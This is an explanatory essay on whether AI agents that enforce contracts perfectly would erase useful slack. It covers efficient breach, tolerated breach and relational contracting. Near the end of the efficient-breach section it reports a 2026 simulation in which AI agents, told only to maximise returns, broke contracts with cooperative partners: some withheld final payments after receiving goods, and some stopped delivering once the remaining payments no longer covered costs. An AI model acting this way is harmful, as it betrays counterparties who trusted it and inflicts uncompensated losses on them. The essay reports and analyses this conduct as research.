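# Would perfectly enforcing AI agents erase the useful slack in contracts and rules?

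## What slack is and why perfect enforcement might remove it

People rarely hold each other to the letter of a contract, and officials rarely apply a law to every case it covers. Slack is the gap between what a contract or rule literally requires and what people in practice demand of those bound by it. Scholars of law and economics, which studies legal rules through their costs and incentives, consider much of this gap useful. But it developed when monitoring compliance, making claims and suing took time and money. AI systems that can monitor deliveries, read contracts and file claims for very little money may close the gap, and some of its benefits might be lost.

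### Two days late

A jam maker orders 10,000 glass jars from a glassworks for $8,000. The contract requires "prompt delivery", and the attached order form gives the date as Monday 1 March. The jars arrive on Wednesday.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires, and a remedy is what a court then orders for the injured party. The order form, read literally, puts the glassworks in breach, and the jam maker could pursue every remedy available. At least four other things may happen.

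The glassworks may pay for the delay. If the jam maker kept workers idle for two days at a cost of $600, a payment of $600 leaves it as well off as a Monday delivery would have. Lawyers call such a payment expectation damages. The parties could also have set a price for lateness in the contract, say $250 a day, which is called liquidated damages. A court can sometimes order specific performance instead, which compels a party to do what it promised. This wouldn't help once the jars have arrived, but it would matter if the glassworks had sold the whole batch to somebody else. Breach with compensation counts as slack because the glassworks paid instead of keeping its promise. Economists call the breach efficient if it leaves the parties better off in total than performance would have, counting the victim's loss.

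Or the jam maker may do nothing, which makes this a tolerated breach. Perhaps nobody at the loading dock checked the date, or perhaps the manager did and let it go because the glassworks had squeezed in a rush order the autumn before. Only the manager's choice is a waiver, which is a right holder's decision not to enforce the right in a given case. The accounts look the same either way, so an outsider can't easily tell how much tolerance is deliberate and how much is inattention.

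The two firms may also change the deal. Suppose the glassworks rings on the Friday before to say that a furnace is down, and the firms agree to Wednesday delivery at a small discount. This is renegotiation, a change of terms by agreement after signing. Missing the original date is then not a breach, because the firms have moved it.

Finally, someone may decide that Wednesday was prompt enough. A date is a rule, whose content the parties fix in advance, while "prompt" is a standard, whose content is settled only when somebody applies it. That person may consider how glassworks usually deliver or whether two days made any difference. This discretion in applying terms fits the definition of slack a little awkwardly, since anyone who finds the delivery prompt will deny that the contract strictly required Monday.

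An incomplete contract does not provide for every circumstance, such as how a broken furnace would affect the delivery date. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, Sklaroff argues that all contracts are incomplete to some degree, because the parties cannot foresee every event and the possible responses to those they do foresee are too complicated to write out. Precise terms also cost money to draft, and that money is wasted if the predictions turn out wrong. Vague terms are cheaper to draft, but disputes over them are expensive. Sklaroff gives the example of a sales agent whose contract asks for "commercially reasonable efforts". Listing all the agent's duties would be absurd, but a bare instruction to sell the product would give a court almost no way to judge how hard the agent had to try.

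### Taking perfect enforcement apart

Perfect enforcement means that every violation is detected, the terms are interpreted correctly, and the prescribed consequence always follows. Legal scholars have debated the idea since the 2000s. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reasons for not wanting it everywhere: disobedience can be productive, emergencies call for human judgment, and social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

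Perfect enforcement has four components, which can exist separately. In the jar example, *detection* is a scanner at the loading dock that logs the pallets on Wednesday morning. *Correct reading* is software that compares the log with the contract and correctly determines that the date on the order form was binding. *Automatic consequence* is a payment system that takes $500 off the invoice under a clause charging $250 a day. *Absence of waiver* means that nobody at the jam maker can cancel the deduction. A firm could install the scanner, the software and the payment link and still let its purchasing manager cancel the charge.

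Major League Baseball runs something close to this. When a batter does not swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate. Cameras track the ball, and software compares its path with the zone. If the result differs from the umpire's call, the call is reversed on the spot.

This happens only if a team asks for it. Human umpires still make every call, and a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it. A team may keep challenging until it has failed twice. The league had also tried full automation, but Wang and colleagues report that only 8% of players and coaches in its 2024 survey wanted it, while 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred human umpires alone.

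Even a rule about where a ball went turned out to be harder to read correctly than it sounds. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional box whose height depends on the batter's stance. A curveball that clips any part of the box is a strike under that definition, but umpires rarely call it one, and players complained about how the machine judged such pitches. After seven years of trials, the league settled on a flat plane over the middle of the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The league had to choose between the text and the practice before anyone could call the machine accurate. Anyone setting up software to interpret "prompt delivery" would face the same choice in a trade where goods due on Monday are usually accepted on Wednesday.

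Even when a consequence is automatic, the parties may still be able to change their minds. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) calls these programs strong or weak depending on how hard they are to revoke or modify. Both kinds execute by themselves, but the parties can easily revoke or modify a weak one.

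Each kind of slack is exposed to different components:

| Kind of slack | Who grants it | Component that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Breach with compensation | The law or the contract, by accepting money in place of performance | Automatic consequence, if it forces performance and does not merely charge for breach |
| Tolerated breach | The holder of the right | Detection, for breaches nobody noticed; absence of waiver, for breaches somebody let pass |
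| Renegotiation | Both parties together | Absence of waiver, if nobody can stop the old terms from running |
| Discretion in applying terms | Whoever reads the terms | Correct reading, if "correct" means literal |

### Whom the agent works for

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for example by negotiating, monitoring, paying or making claims. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models that only produce text on request with agents, which plan how to reach a goal and carry out the plan with limited supervision. An agent that enforces terms can hold one of three positions, and its position affects which kinds of slack it could leave in place.

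It may work for one party. The jam maker's agent could waive the late charge if the jam maker had authorized it to. Kolt treats the limits of authority and loyalty as central problems with AI agents, and both arise here. Told to "recover every dollar the contracts allow," the software would charge for the two days, but told to "keep our suppliers happy," it would waive the charge, and both instructions are plausible. Agency law has long dealt with such questions for human representatives, though Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reviews work by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott that cautions against applying that law to AI indiscriminately.

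The enforcing agent may be a neutral that both parties appoint, such as an arbitrator, who acts as a private judge. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration body, announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, the parties must actively opt in, and the system drafts an award under supervision. Because a neutral has no claim of its own to waive, it can allow slack only through how it reads the terms.

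The agent may instead work for the state. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines agents that look for tax evasion, or watch street cameras for traffic violations and issue citations, and that might in time decide which laws to enforce and against whom. In public law, the closest equivalent to waiver is an official's choice not to act. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American local ordinances, defines enforcement discretion as how much a person's exposure depends on official choice rather than their own conduct. This discretion is greatest where a law exposes many people to enforcement and lets officials choose among them. The jam maker gives up its own money when it lets a breach pass, whereas an official who does so is exercising power over someone else and may be doing a favour.

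By late 2026, companies quite widely use AI agents to act for one party to a contract, mostly around the time of signing. Amazon's marketplace for business software now offers agents that review contract terms, check a vendor's security and buy within a preset budget, as Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. An executive at one compliance company told Shao that he expects small purchases to become fully autonomous and humans to always be involved in deals of seven figures or more. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

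AI work done after a contract is signed is closer to enforcement. PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026) describes how Docusign's AI flags discounts, credits and renewals that companies can miss in their signed supplier agreements. Claiming the money is a separate step. Consumers use AI to press their claims too. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* tells of a New York tenant who had ChatGPT draft a letter calling a rent increase retaliation for her complaints about broken laundry machines. She got the machines fixed. On the company side, the insurer Allstate sends about 50,000 claims messages a day, and AI writes nearly all of them for its staff to check.

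### The argument in four premises

The worry that AI agents would erase useful slack rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Slack has value.
2. It exists because enforcement is costly and imperfect.
3. AI will make enforcement nearly perfect.
4. Neither the agents nor the people who write the terms will put the slack back.

The argument depends on all of these premises. For instance, if people tolerate breaches for reasons unrelated to cost, cheaper enforcement may not change their behaviour. The premises also require different kinds of evidence.

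Economic theory can help show whether slack has value by comparing the parties' total gains with and without it, and so can studies of how people use contracts. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that automatic contracts rest on a narrow view of what law does. People write terms they know are unenforceable, keep others vague on purpose, and choose not to enforce some that they could. For public law, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the law excuses some minor violations and that other violations, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, can be socially desirable.

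Some evidence counts against slack. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, argues that exchange and public accountability require predictable, impersonal rules, and it lists selective enforcement among the practices that sustain corrupt systems. Slack can also benefit the wrong party. Hoffman cites figures showing that in 2023, patients in American health plans under the Affordable Care Act appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims, and that most of the appeals succeeded. The burden of enforcing a right protected insurers in these cases, and the patients who didn't appeal were probably not doing so out of generosity.

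The premise about costly enforcement is a causal claim. Kolt traces partial detection and enforcement to the limited capacity of people and their organisations, and *Smart contracts and transaction costs* notes that incomplete contract theory treats enforcement by an outside party, such as a court, as costly. Sklaroff says firms avoid expensive and unpredictable lawsuits by relying on their past dealings and expected future business. A relational contract is an understanding that lasts because both sides value those future dealings. But the jam maker's manager who repaid a favour was not thinking about legal fees. The best tests of the causal claim are cases where enforcement was already cheap and people could have insisted on their rights.

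The evidence on whether AI will make enforcement nearly perfect concerns what the systems can do and how the people they are used against respond. Kolt thinks that agents working at superhuman speed and scale could for the first time discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. Tests of how accurately models read legal terms also bear on the question, as do experiences like baseball's and the countermoves people make. Hoffman expects firms to meet consumers' bots with bots of their own, and to stop taking a well-written legal letter as a sign that the sender will go further, now that anyone can produce one for free. Consumers could then make claims cheaply but would not find them much easier to win.

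Experiments with AI models bear on whether agents would restore slack themselves. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, gave different models identical cases in which breaking a contract was efficient, and the share of answers recommending breach ran from 3.9% for one model to 100% for another. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests agents on incomplete contracts that do not execute themselves, so an agent must choose whether to keep the deal it negotiated. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines hold-up, the use of a partner's sunk investment to extract a better price. A contract open to renegotiation had raised investment in an experiment with people, but it did not protect the investment between two AI agents. PYMNTS reports that in more than 180,000 negotiations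 MIT researchers ran between AI agents, warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. That result concerns making deals, though, and an agent that negotiates warmly might still charge for every late delivery after signing.

Another kind of evidence is how drafters change terms when they expect strict enforcement. Baseball's officials redrew the strike zone to match what umpires already called. Hoffman predicts that firms would change consumer contracts in ways less favorable to customers, making the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and the deadlines and paperwork stricter. This would bring back slack, but for the firm rather than the customer.

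## Efficient breach: when breaking a contract and paying is better than performing

Breach with compensation has a more developed economic theory than the other kinds of slack, and it is probably the least threatened by perfect enforcement. The theory works only if people who break contracts pay for the harm, so a system that made payment certain would mostly help. A system that made delivery unavoidable would prevent efficient breach, though even then the parties may be able to negotiate a release.

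### From Holmes to Posner

Scholars usually trace the idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he argued that a contractual duty is only a prediction that "you must pay damages if you do not keep it". He was describing how the law looks to a "bad man", who wants to know what the courts will do to him and doesn't care about right and wrong.

Holmes may not have held this view. Brooks (2006), in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, cites an 1872 review in which Holmes denied that a legal duty exists where the law lets a person pay to avoid it. In a 1928 letter, Holmes also rejected the idea that people who sign contracts are promising to pay damages. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* draws the opposite conclusion from his 1872 writing, which it treats as an early claim that nobody has a strict duty to perform a contract, only a duty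 to pay for not performing.

Birmingham (1970), in *Breach of Contract, Damage Measures, and Economic Efficiency*, went beyond description and argued that "repudiation of obligations should be encouraged" if the person breaking the contract still comes out ahead after making the other side as well off as performance would have. Richard Posner, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, took up the argument in his 1972 textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, credits Posner's promotion of the theory with making it influential.

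In 1936, Lon Fuller and William Perdue asked why courts usually award the victim of a breach the profit it expected to make, since the victim never had that profit. Posner's argument seemed to explain why. He argued that this award, unlike a smaller or larger one, gives people a reason to perform exactly when performance is the best use of the resources. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, tentatively endorsed the theory in the early 1980s but warned that it left out the moral obligation to keep promises, the difficulty of measuring value in court, and the cost of bargaining and disputes.

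### One machine and two buyers

A manufacturer agrees to build a machine for a factory for $100,000. The machine costs $80,000 to build and is worth $130,000 to the factory, so the deal would earn the manufacturer $20,000 and leave the factory $30,000 better off. If the manufacturer breaches before the factory has paid, expectation damages are $30,000, the amount that leaves the factory as well off as delivery would.

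Suppose that before delivery, a rival offers to buy the machine for the full amount it is worth to the rival. The seller can build only one, and the buyer can't find another elsewhere. If the seller breaches, it collects the offer, spends 80 on building and pays 30 in damages. At an offer of 140 it makes 30, which is more than the 20 from performing, so it breaches. At 120 it would make only 10, so it performs. The break-even offer is 130, which is also what the machine is worth to the buyer. A seller that cares only about its own profit will therefore sell the machine to whichever firm values it more.

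The same reasoning applies when building costs rise, as Klass shows with a similar sale. If no rival appears but the cost of building rises to 120, the seller still delivers, since losing 20 is better than paying 30 in damages. If the cost rises to 140, the machine would cost more to build than it is worth to the buyer, and the seller pays the damages instead.

Smaller awards would lead to worse decisions. Suppose the buyer has spent 10 on strengthening its factory floor. Reliance damages repay only what the victim spent expecting performance. They would come to 10, so the seller would breach for any offer above 110. Restitution returns only what the victim handed over to the other side. This buyer has handed over nothing, so the seller would breach for any offer above 100.

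Unreliable payment has the same effect as a small award. If the seller expects to pay the 30 only half the time, breach costs it 15 on average, and it will breach for any offer above 115. If it accepts an offer of 120, it gains 5 on average and the buyer loses 15. The net loss is 10 because the machine goes to a firm that values it 10 less than the buyer does. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the seller pays, it breaches for offers above 100 + 30*p*.

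The theory therefore depends on reliable enforcement. Klass (2012), in *To Perform or Pay Damages*, says that recovering damages has to be fairly cheap, which it is when the party in breach pays willingly or at least doesn't obstruct. The law can sensibly put a price on failing to deliver, but he sees no point in adding a second price for refusing to pay the first. On his reading, the theory even supports punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss) against a seller that knowingly breaches and then refuses to pay. A seller that honestly misunderstood the contract would owe only ordinary damages.

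Some breaches are not efficient. A factory that accepts the machine and then refuses to pay for it takes 100 from the seller without moving anything to a better use, and other sellers will become warier of giving credit. Posner called for harsh treatment of such opportunists in later editions of his textbook. Perfect enforcement against them would not prevent any efficient breaches.

### Why victims rarely recover everything

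Payment half the time is a less extreme assumption than it may sound, because full compensation is unusual. Victims generally have to sue or settle, and both cost money. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, observes that nearly everyone in the debate sees litigation costs and unrecoverable lawyers' fees as a serious difficulty for the theory. If the factory must spend 12 to win 30, it ends up with 18. If it would have to spend 35, it won't sue, and a seller that knows this will breach for anything above 100.

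The victim must also prove its case, and legal rules limit which losses it can claim. Some valid claims fail because evidence is lacking or a judge makes a mistake. Shiffrin points out that even defenders of expectation damages accept that a victim may not be compensated for the hours it spends looking for another supplier.

AI agents that cheaply notice breaches, assemble records and file claims could close part of this gap. As payment became more likely, the seller's break-even offer would rise from 115 towards 130. But certain payment helps little if the amount is wrong, and the amount is harder to get right. The 130 is what the machine is worth to the buyer's business, and Klass notes that one party rarely knows what its breach will cost the other. The buyer's agent would have an incentive to claim that the machine was worth 150. If a court or an automated system accepted that, damages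 would be 50, and the seller would turn down an offer of 140 that it ought to take.

Reputation can also deter sellers from breaching. Suppose a breach would cost the seller another 15 in lost business because other customers would hear about it. If the seller always has to pay damages, its break-even offer rises to 145, which is too high. If it pays them only half the time, the break-even offer is 130, which is right, though nothing guarantees such a match in practice. Klass quotes the legal scholars Charles Goetz and Robert Scott, who argued that the best legal penalty may be lower to account for reputational losses. Where reputation already deters many breaches, some weakness in enforcement may therefore be useful, because perfect enforcement of full damages would deter some breaches that leave the parties better off.

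Guaranteed compensation can also make the victim of a breach careless. Klass gives the example of a buyer who can spend $200 early on equipment to save $40, but there is a 20% chance that the seller will breach and the equipment will be useless. The purchase loses $8 on average, because an 80% chance of saving $40 is worth $32 and a 20% chance of wasting $200 costs $40. A buyer who expects full damages will make the purchase anyway, because the seller will bear the loss if there is a breach. The economist Steven Shavell showed that no measure of damages leads both sides to the right decisions in every situation. These problems are reasons to adjust the amount of damages, but they don't justify making payment depend on whether the victim can afford a lawyer.

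### Forcing delivery

Now suppose the buyer can insist on the machine itself, either because a court will order specific performance or because software will transfer the machine on the due date whatever happens. If a rival offers 160, the seller can no longer breach and pay 30.

The seller can still ask the buyer to release it from the contract. Delivery is worth 30 to the buyer, so the buyer will want more than 30 to agree. Selling to the rival would bring in 60 more than the contract price, so the seller will pay anything less than 60 for the release. A release at 45 leaves each firm 15 better off than delivery would, and the rival gets the machine.

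Economists know this reasoning as the Coase theorem: if people can trade legal rights cheaply, the rights will end up with those who value them most, whoever held them at the start. Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, use it to argue that the simple theory is "vacuous". The theory assumes a frictionless world, where the parties would reach the efficient result under any remedy, so it can't explain why anyone should prefer damages. Bargaining could even prevent the harm done by unreliable payment. When the rival offers 120 and the seller expects to pay only half the time, breach gains the seller 5 and costs the buyer 15. The buyer could therefore offer the seller between 5 and 15 to perform.

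In practice, negotiation costs money. At an offer of 160, the release creates a gain of 30 for the two firms to share. If lawyers, delay and haggling would cost them more than 30 in total, the deal isn't worth making, and the machine goes to the buyer even though the rival would have made better use of it. At an offer of 140, the gain is only 10, so costs above 10 would block the release.

Negotiations over a release can also fail because neither firm knows the other's limit and neither can bargain with anyone else. A buyer that wrongly suspects the rival offered 200 may demand 80 for the release, which is more than the seller could gain from the sale. If the buyer knows who the rival is, it can take delivery and resell the machine to the rival, which values it most. But often only the seller will know who made the offer.

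Each remedy therefore has a drawback. Damages require somebody to measure the buyer's loss, and compelled delivery requires the firms to agree on a price for release. Klass considers the choice between them an empirical question on which there is very little data. Ulen, in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance* (1984), argued that routine specific performance would be the least costly remedy for getting the goods to whoever values them most.

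Courts in civil-law countries order performance by default, while those in common-law countries such as the United States award expectation damages (Engel, 2024, *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?*). Businesses in civil-law countries evidently manage, so commerce can continue under compelled performance, though leaving a bad deal may be more expensive. Unlike an automatic transfer, a court order requires the buyer to ask for it, and the buyer can decide not to.

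### Who deserves the gain

Efficient breach may not deserve protection at all. Daniel Friedmann's *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989) is one of the best-known attacks on it. The objection is that if the contract gives the buyer a right to the machine, the seller has no more right to sell it to the rival than a thief has to take a car and leave its value in cash. Markovits and Schwartz, who go on to defend damages, acknowledge the force of the comparison, since the law has no doctrine of efficient theft. Another objection is that the whole extra gain goes to the party that broke its word. With damages of 30 and an offer of 160, the buyer gets the 30 it expected, while the seller makes 50 instead of 20.

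Klass replies that the buyer receives its share in advance, through a lower price. Suppose both firms see a one-in-ten chance of an offer of 160. Under damages, the seller would keep the extra 30, which is worth 3 on average. Under compelled delivery, if the firms split the 30 evenly, each would get 15, worth 1.5 on average. The seller would therefore charge about 1.5 more for a contract that let the buyer insist on the machine.

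Now suppose that negotiating a release costs each firm 5. Each then keeps only 10 of the gain, which is worth 1 on average. The seller would cut its price by up to 2 to have damages instead, and the buyer would accept any cut above 1, so both firms prefer damages with a price cut between 1 and 2. This is a good reply where buyers understand the remedies and sellers compete on price, but it is weaker for a consumer who has never thought about remedies.

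A lower price doesn't answer Shiffrin, because she objects mainly to the reason given for the remedy. She argues that the law shouldn't favour damages on the ground that they encourage people to break promises for profit. Contract law treats promises as its foundation, and people generally have to keep a promise even when something better comes along, unless the other side releases them. A citizen who took promising seriously could not accept this justification for damages, and if everybody accepted it, trust would suffer.

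She also points out that before the contract, the buyer could not have forced the seller to sell, however profitable the sale. It seems odd, then, that the seller may force the buyer to find a replacement afterwards. Anyone persuaded by this would see compelled delivery as preventing a wrong, and would not count the loss of efficient breach against perfect enforcement.

Markovits and Schwartz try to address the moral problem by reinterpreting the promise. They argue that when one sophisticated firm agrees to sell another a machine, the seller promises either to deliver it or to pay what the buyer would have gained from delivery. The buyer accepted a price that made sense only on those terms. On this reading, a seller that takes the rival's offer and pays the 30 has kept its promise.

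Critics of this view doubt that firms mean "deliver or pay" when they promise to deliver. Shiffrin notes that a buyer who sues has to show only that the seller failed to deliver. If the promise were really "deliver or pay", one would expect the buyer to have to show that the seller did neither. Klass adds that sophisticated firms know how to write contracts with an explicit option to pay, and often do, so it would be strange for them to leave the option out when they wanted it. The critics seem to have the stronger case, at least until somebody finds out what firms think they are signing. Even if the promise were "deliver or pay", a seller that did neither would have broken it, so this reading wouldn't excuse weak enforcement.

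Brooks proposes an equally efficient alternative that lets the buyer choose between insisting on delivery and taking the seller's gain from selling elsewhere, a remedy called disgorgement. At an offer of 160, the seller's gain is 60 and delivery is worth only 30 to the buyer, so the buyer takes the money. At 120, the gain is only 20, so the buyer insists on the machine. The buyer's choice changes at an offer of 130, which is again the dividing line.

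Sellers might stop looking for better offers if they had to surrender all the proceeds, so Brooks would let them keep enough to cover reasonable search costs. He also thinks courts will often find it easier to establish a seller's costs than the value a buyer places on the goods.

The table compares the remedies in the machine example, leaving out search and bargaining costs. Each cell shows which firm gets the machine, followed by the buyer's and seller's average gains.

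| Remedy | Rival offers 120 | Rival offers 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Damages of 30, always paid | Buyer; 30 and 20 | Rival; 30 and 50 |
| Damages of 30, paid half the time | Rival; 15 and 25 | Rival; 15 and 65 |
| Compelled delivery, release agreed at 45 | Buyer; 30 and 20 (no release) | Rival; 45 and 35 |
| Compelled delivery, bargaining fails | Buyer; 30 and 20 | Buyer; 30 and 20 |
| Buyer chooses delivery or the seller's gain | Buyer; 30 and 20 | Rival; 60 and 20 |

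Waste occurs when unreliable damages lead the seller to sell the machine to a rival offering 120, and when failed bargaining prevents a sale to a rival offering 160. More reliable payment of damages would fix the first problem. Stricter enforcement of delivery would make the second more common if it left the parties no easy way to cancel.

### What informed parties choose

Klass thinks few economists would still defend the simple theory, and he offers a revised one. Because the remedy affects the price, both parties benefit from choosing the remedy that creates the largest total gain. They usually know more about their deal than a legislature does, so the law should often let them choose. Some will want expectation damages. A new supplier without a track record might accept a heavy penalty to show that it is reliable, and a seller worried that its costs will jump might charge less in exchange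 for very low damages.

If expectation damages were the best remedy for most deals, well-advised parties would probably write something like them into their contracts. In *The Myth of Optimal Expectation Damages*, Arnold, Dixon and colleagues (2020) looked for this in international debt contracts, many of which let the borrower repay early on stated terms. Those terms are economically equivalent to damages for early repayment. They found little evidence that the parties preferred the expectation measure.

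The finding counts against the textbook answer, but debt is an unusual test because early repayment doesn't move a machine to a firm that can use it better. The loan's terms may mostly determine who bears the risk of changing interest rates, and Klass argues that a contract that only shifts risk can't have an efficient breach.

Under the revised theory, software that applied whatever remedy the parties had chosen would preserve this slack wherever that remedy was a payment. It would cause trouble mainly where they had accepted a harsh remedy because they didn't expect anyone to use it.

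### What AI advisers recommend

People can also lose the benefits of efficient breach when an adviser talks them out of breaching. In a November 2025 working paper, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five of the most advanced AI systems at the time. They asked the systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up and damages would fully compensate the other side. They report that in the baseline cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 always recommended breach, Google's Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time.

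Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at an offer of about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain their disagreement. Rizner and Krzus suggest that the models may have had different norms about keeping promises. A seller that followed Claude Opus 4.1 would have given up nearly every breach that the theory recommends, even without any enforcement. GPT-5 agreed with the theory every time, but the victim was sure to get full compensation in those cases, so its answers don't show whether it would have been more cautious about a victim who could not afford to sue.

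Adding a liquidated-damages clause to the contract made the models more willing to recommend breaking it, by an average of 8.9 percentage points. The increase reached 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1, while GPT-5 was already at 100% and could not rise. In experiments the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan published in 2010, people were also more willing to take advantage of an efficient breach if the contract contained such a clause, apparently because they took the stated price as permission to breach. Parties who want their agents to treat payment as an acceptable alternative to performance may therefore benefit from including one.

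Telling the models to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal AI, recommends checking important advice against several systems. He also suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI advice consider naming a "model of record" in the contract.

These percentages describe models from 2025. By August 2026, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* had tested newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) in a simulation where agents had to carry out supply contracts over eleven weeks. The simulation had no court and no damages, so *p* in the machine example would be zero. When told only to maximise their own returns, the agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games.

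Many of these breaches were clearly inefficient. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the 90% rate when playing the customer, typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived. One supplier run by Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped. It compared its own costs with the payment it would forfeit, but nothing made it count the customer's loss. Expectation damages are meant to make the breaching party count that loss.

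The breach rate fell considerably, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when agents were told not to breach first or told that they would deal with the same partner again. The agents also earned less, because much of their advantage over a model contractor that kept its promises had come from breaking theirs.

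## Tolerated breach: why people often do not enforce their rights

Businesses often let a breach pass without asking for compensation, although the theory of efficient breach assumes that the victim gets paid. They do this partly because claims are expensive to make, and AI agents would probably weaken that reason. They also do it to keep a valuable customer or supplier, and that reason can survive cheaper enforcement as long as somebody is free to waive the claim. Better enforcement may still do harm by reducing what a business loses when a partner stops trusting it.

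### Manufacturers and merchants

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, most of them connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. He asked ten purchasing agents whether they could cancel an order. Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. All ten expected to cancel freely and to pay at most for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer said clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach, because they didn't think they had done anything wrong.

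Firms settled most disputes in a similar way. Even firms with a detailed agreement about late delivery often negotiated as if the agreement didn't exist. One purchasing agent said that you don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

Macaulay attributes this restraint partly to lawyers' substantial fees and to trials that could take executives away from their work for days. AI agents could reduce both the fees and the lost time. But even in 1963, threatening to call a lawyer cost no more than a stamp or a phone call, and businessmen were still wary of it because it soured relations. A lawsuit often led to what Macaulay calls a "divorce" between the firms. This is evidence against the premise that slack exists only because enforcement is expensive.

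Macaulay's study is fairly weak evidence, though. He called it preliminary and warned of sampling bias. Levy doubts that all its details still hold, since companies now have larger legal departments and probably negotiate contracts more carefully. But she adds that later research has kept finding that personal and business relationships matter a great deal to how people use contracts.

Macaulay's firms also had trouble knowing what their contracts required. Buyers and sellers each sent forms with their own fine print on the back, and clerks filed the conflicting forms without reading them. A packaging manufacturer that audited its orders on sample days in the 1950s found that between 59.5% and 75% of them had no agreed terms or no binding contract. An AI agent strictly enforcing those orders would first have had to decide which side's terms applied.

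Trades with their own courts offer a better test, because enforcement there was already quick and fairly cheap. Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* studies the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. The association aims to reach a judgment within six months and can expel a member who ignores one. Although its arbitrators know the industry well, they apply the written terms strictly instead of deciding cases by custom, even if the parties had been behaving differently for years.

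Bernstein explains this by distinguishing two sets of norms. While merchants expect to keep trading, they follow relationship-preserving norms, under which they may accept late or imperfect deliveries. Once the relationship has broken down, they want a third party to apply end-game norms. A merchant who accepts goods two days late from a regular supplier isn't necessarily agreeing that the contract allows two days' delay.

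The cotton trade works in much the same way. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that merchants and mills typically adjusted their deals several times before anyone went to arbitration. They accepted late payment, extended deadlines or took substitute goods. When they punished a partner, they might claim money or refuse to deal for a season or two, then go back to cooperating. Of the cases one cotton tribunal heard between 1975 and 1996, 54% clearly involved parties who did not intend to deal with each other again, often because one of them had run into financial trouble, closed an office or lost the person who handled the relationship.

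Cotton merchants had a practical reason to forgive breaches, because weather, storage and transport often caused accidental ones, even among careful traders. An inspector could establish whether a shipment matched the contract but not whether the seller had cheated. If merchants had punished every bad shipment, they would have ended good relationships over accidents. Waiting for a pattern of breaches gave them better evidence of who was dishonest and made their complaints more credible to other merchants.

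Like the inspector, AI monitoring could record every late delivery without showing why it was late. It could still help a forgiving merchant by keeping an accurate history, but it would cause problems if it filed a claim for the first late bale.

Strict tribunals made it safer for cotton merchants to be lenient. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American law on sales of goods, repeated leniency can count as a waiver or as a change to the contract. A buyer who keeps accepting late cotton may therefore lose the right to insist on the deadline in future. The cotton tribunals rejected arguments of this kind, so a merchant could be lenient without giving up that right. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has at most shown that the Code's approach is inferior under some conditions. But her evidence suggests that strict reading of contracts and tolerance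 can coexist if the holder of a right chooses when to ask for a strict reading.

### Terms people don't plan to enforce

Some of the unenforceable terms that Levy describes still affect how people behave. Employers use non-compete clauses, which restrict where employees can work next, even in states where the law often makes those clauses void. Employees who don't know this tend to obey them. Some couples sign marital agreements with a financial penalty for infidelity to tell each other what they expect, though many courts refuse to enforce the penalty.

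AI agents could affect these terms in opposite ways. An employee's agent that checked the law would advise her to ignore the void clause, and few people other than her employer would object. Software that carried out the text without checking the law would take the money from the unfaithful spouse, even though a court would have refused to. Only the first is perfect enforcement in the full sense, because the second enforces a term that the law does not.

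Vague terms let the parties adapt as their relationship develops, and a valid term that nobody enforces can still influence how they bargain. Divorcing couples, for example, often settle custody and support between themselves, knowing roughly what a judge would order. Cheaper enforcement wouldn't necessarily end this kind of bargaining, and it could help a spouse who previously couldn't afford to make a credible threat to enforce their rights.

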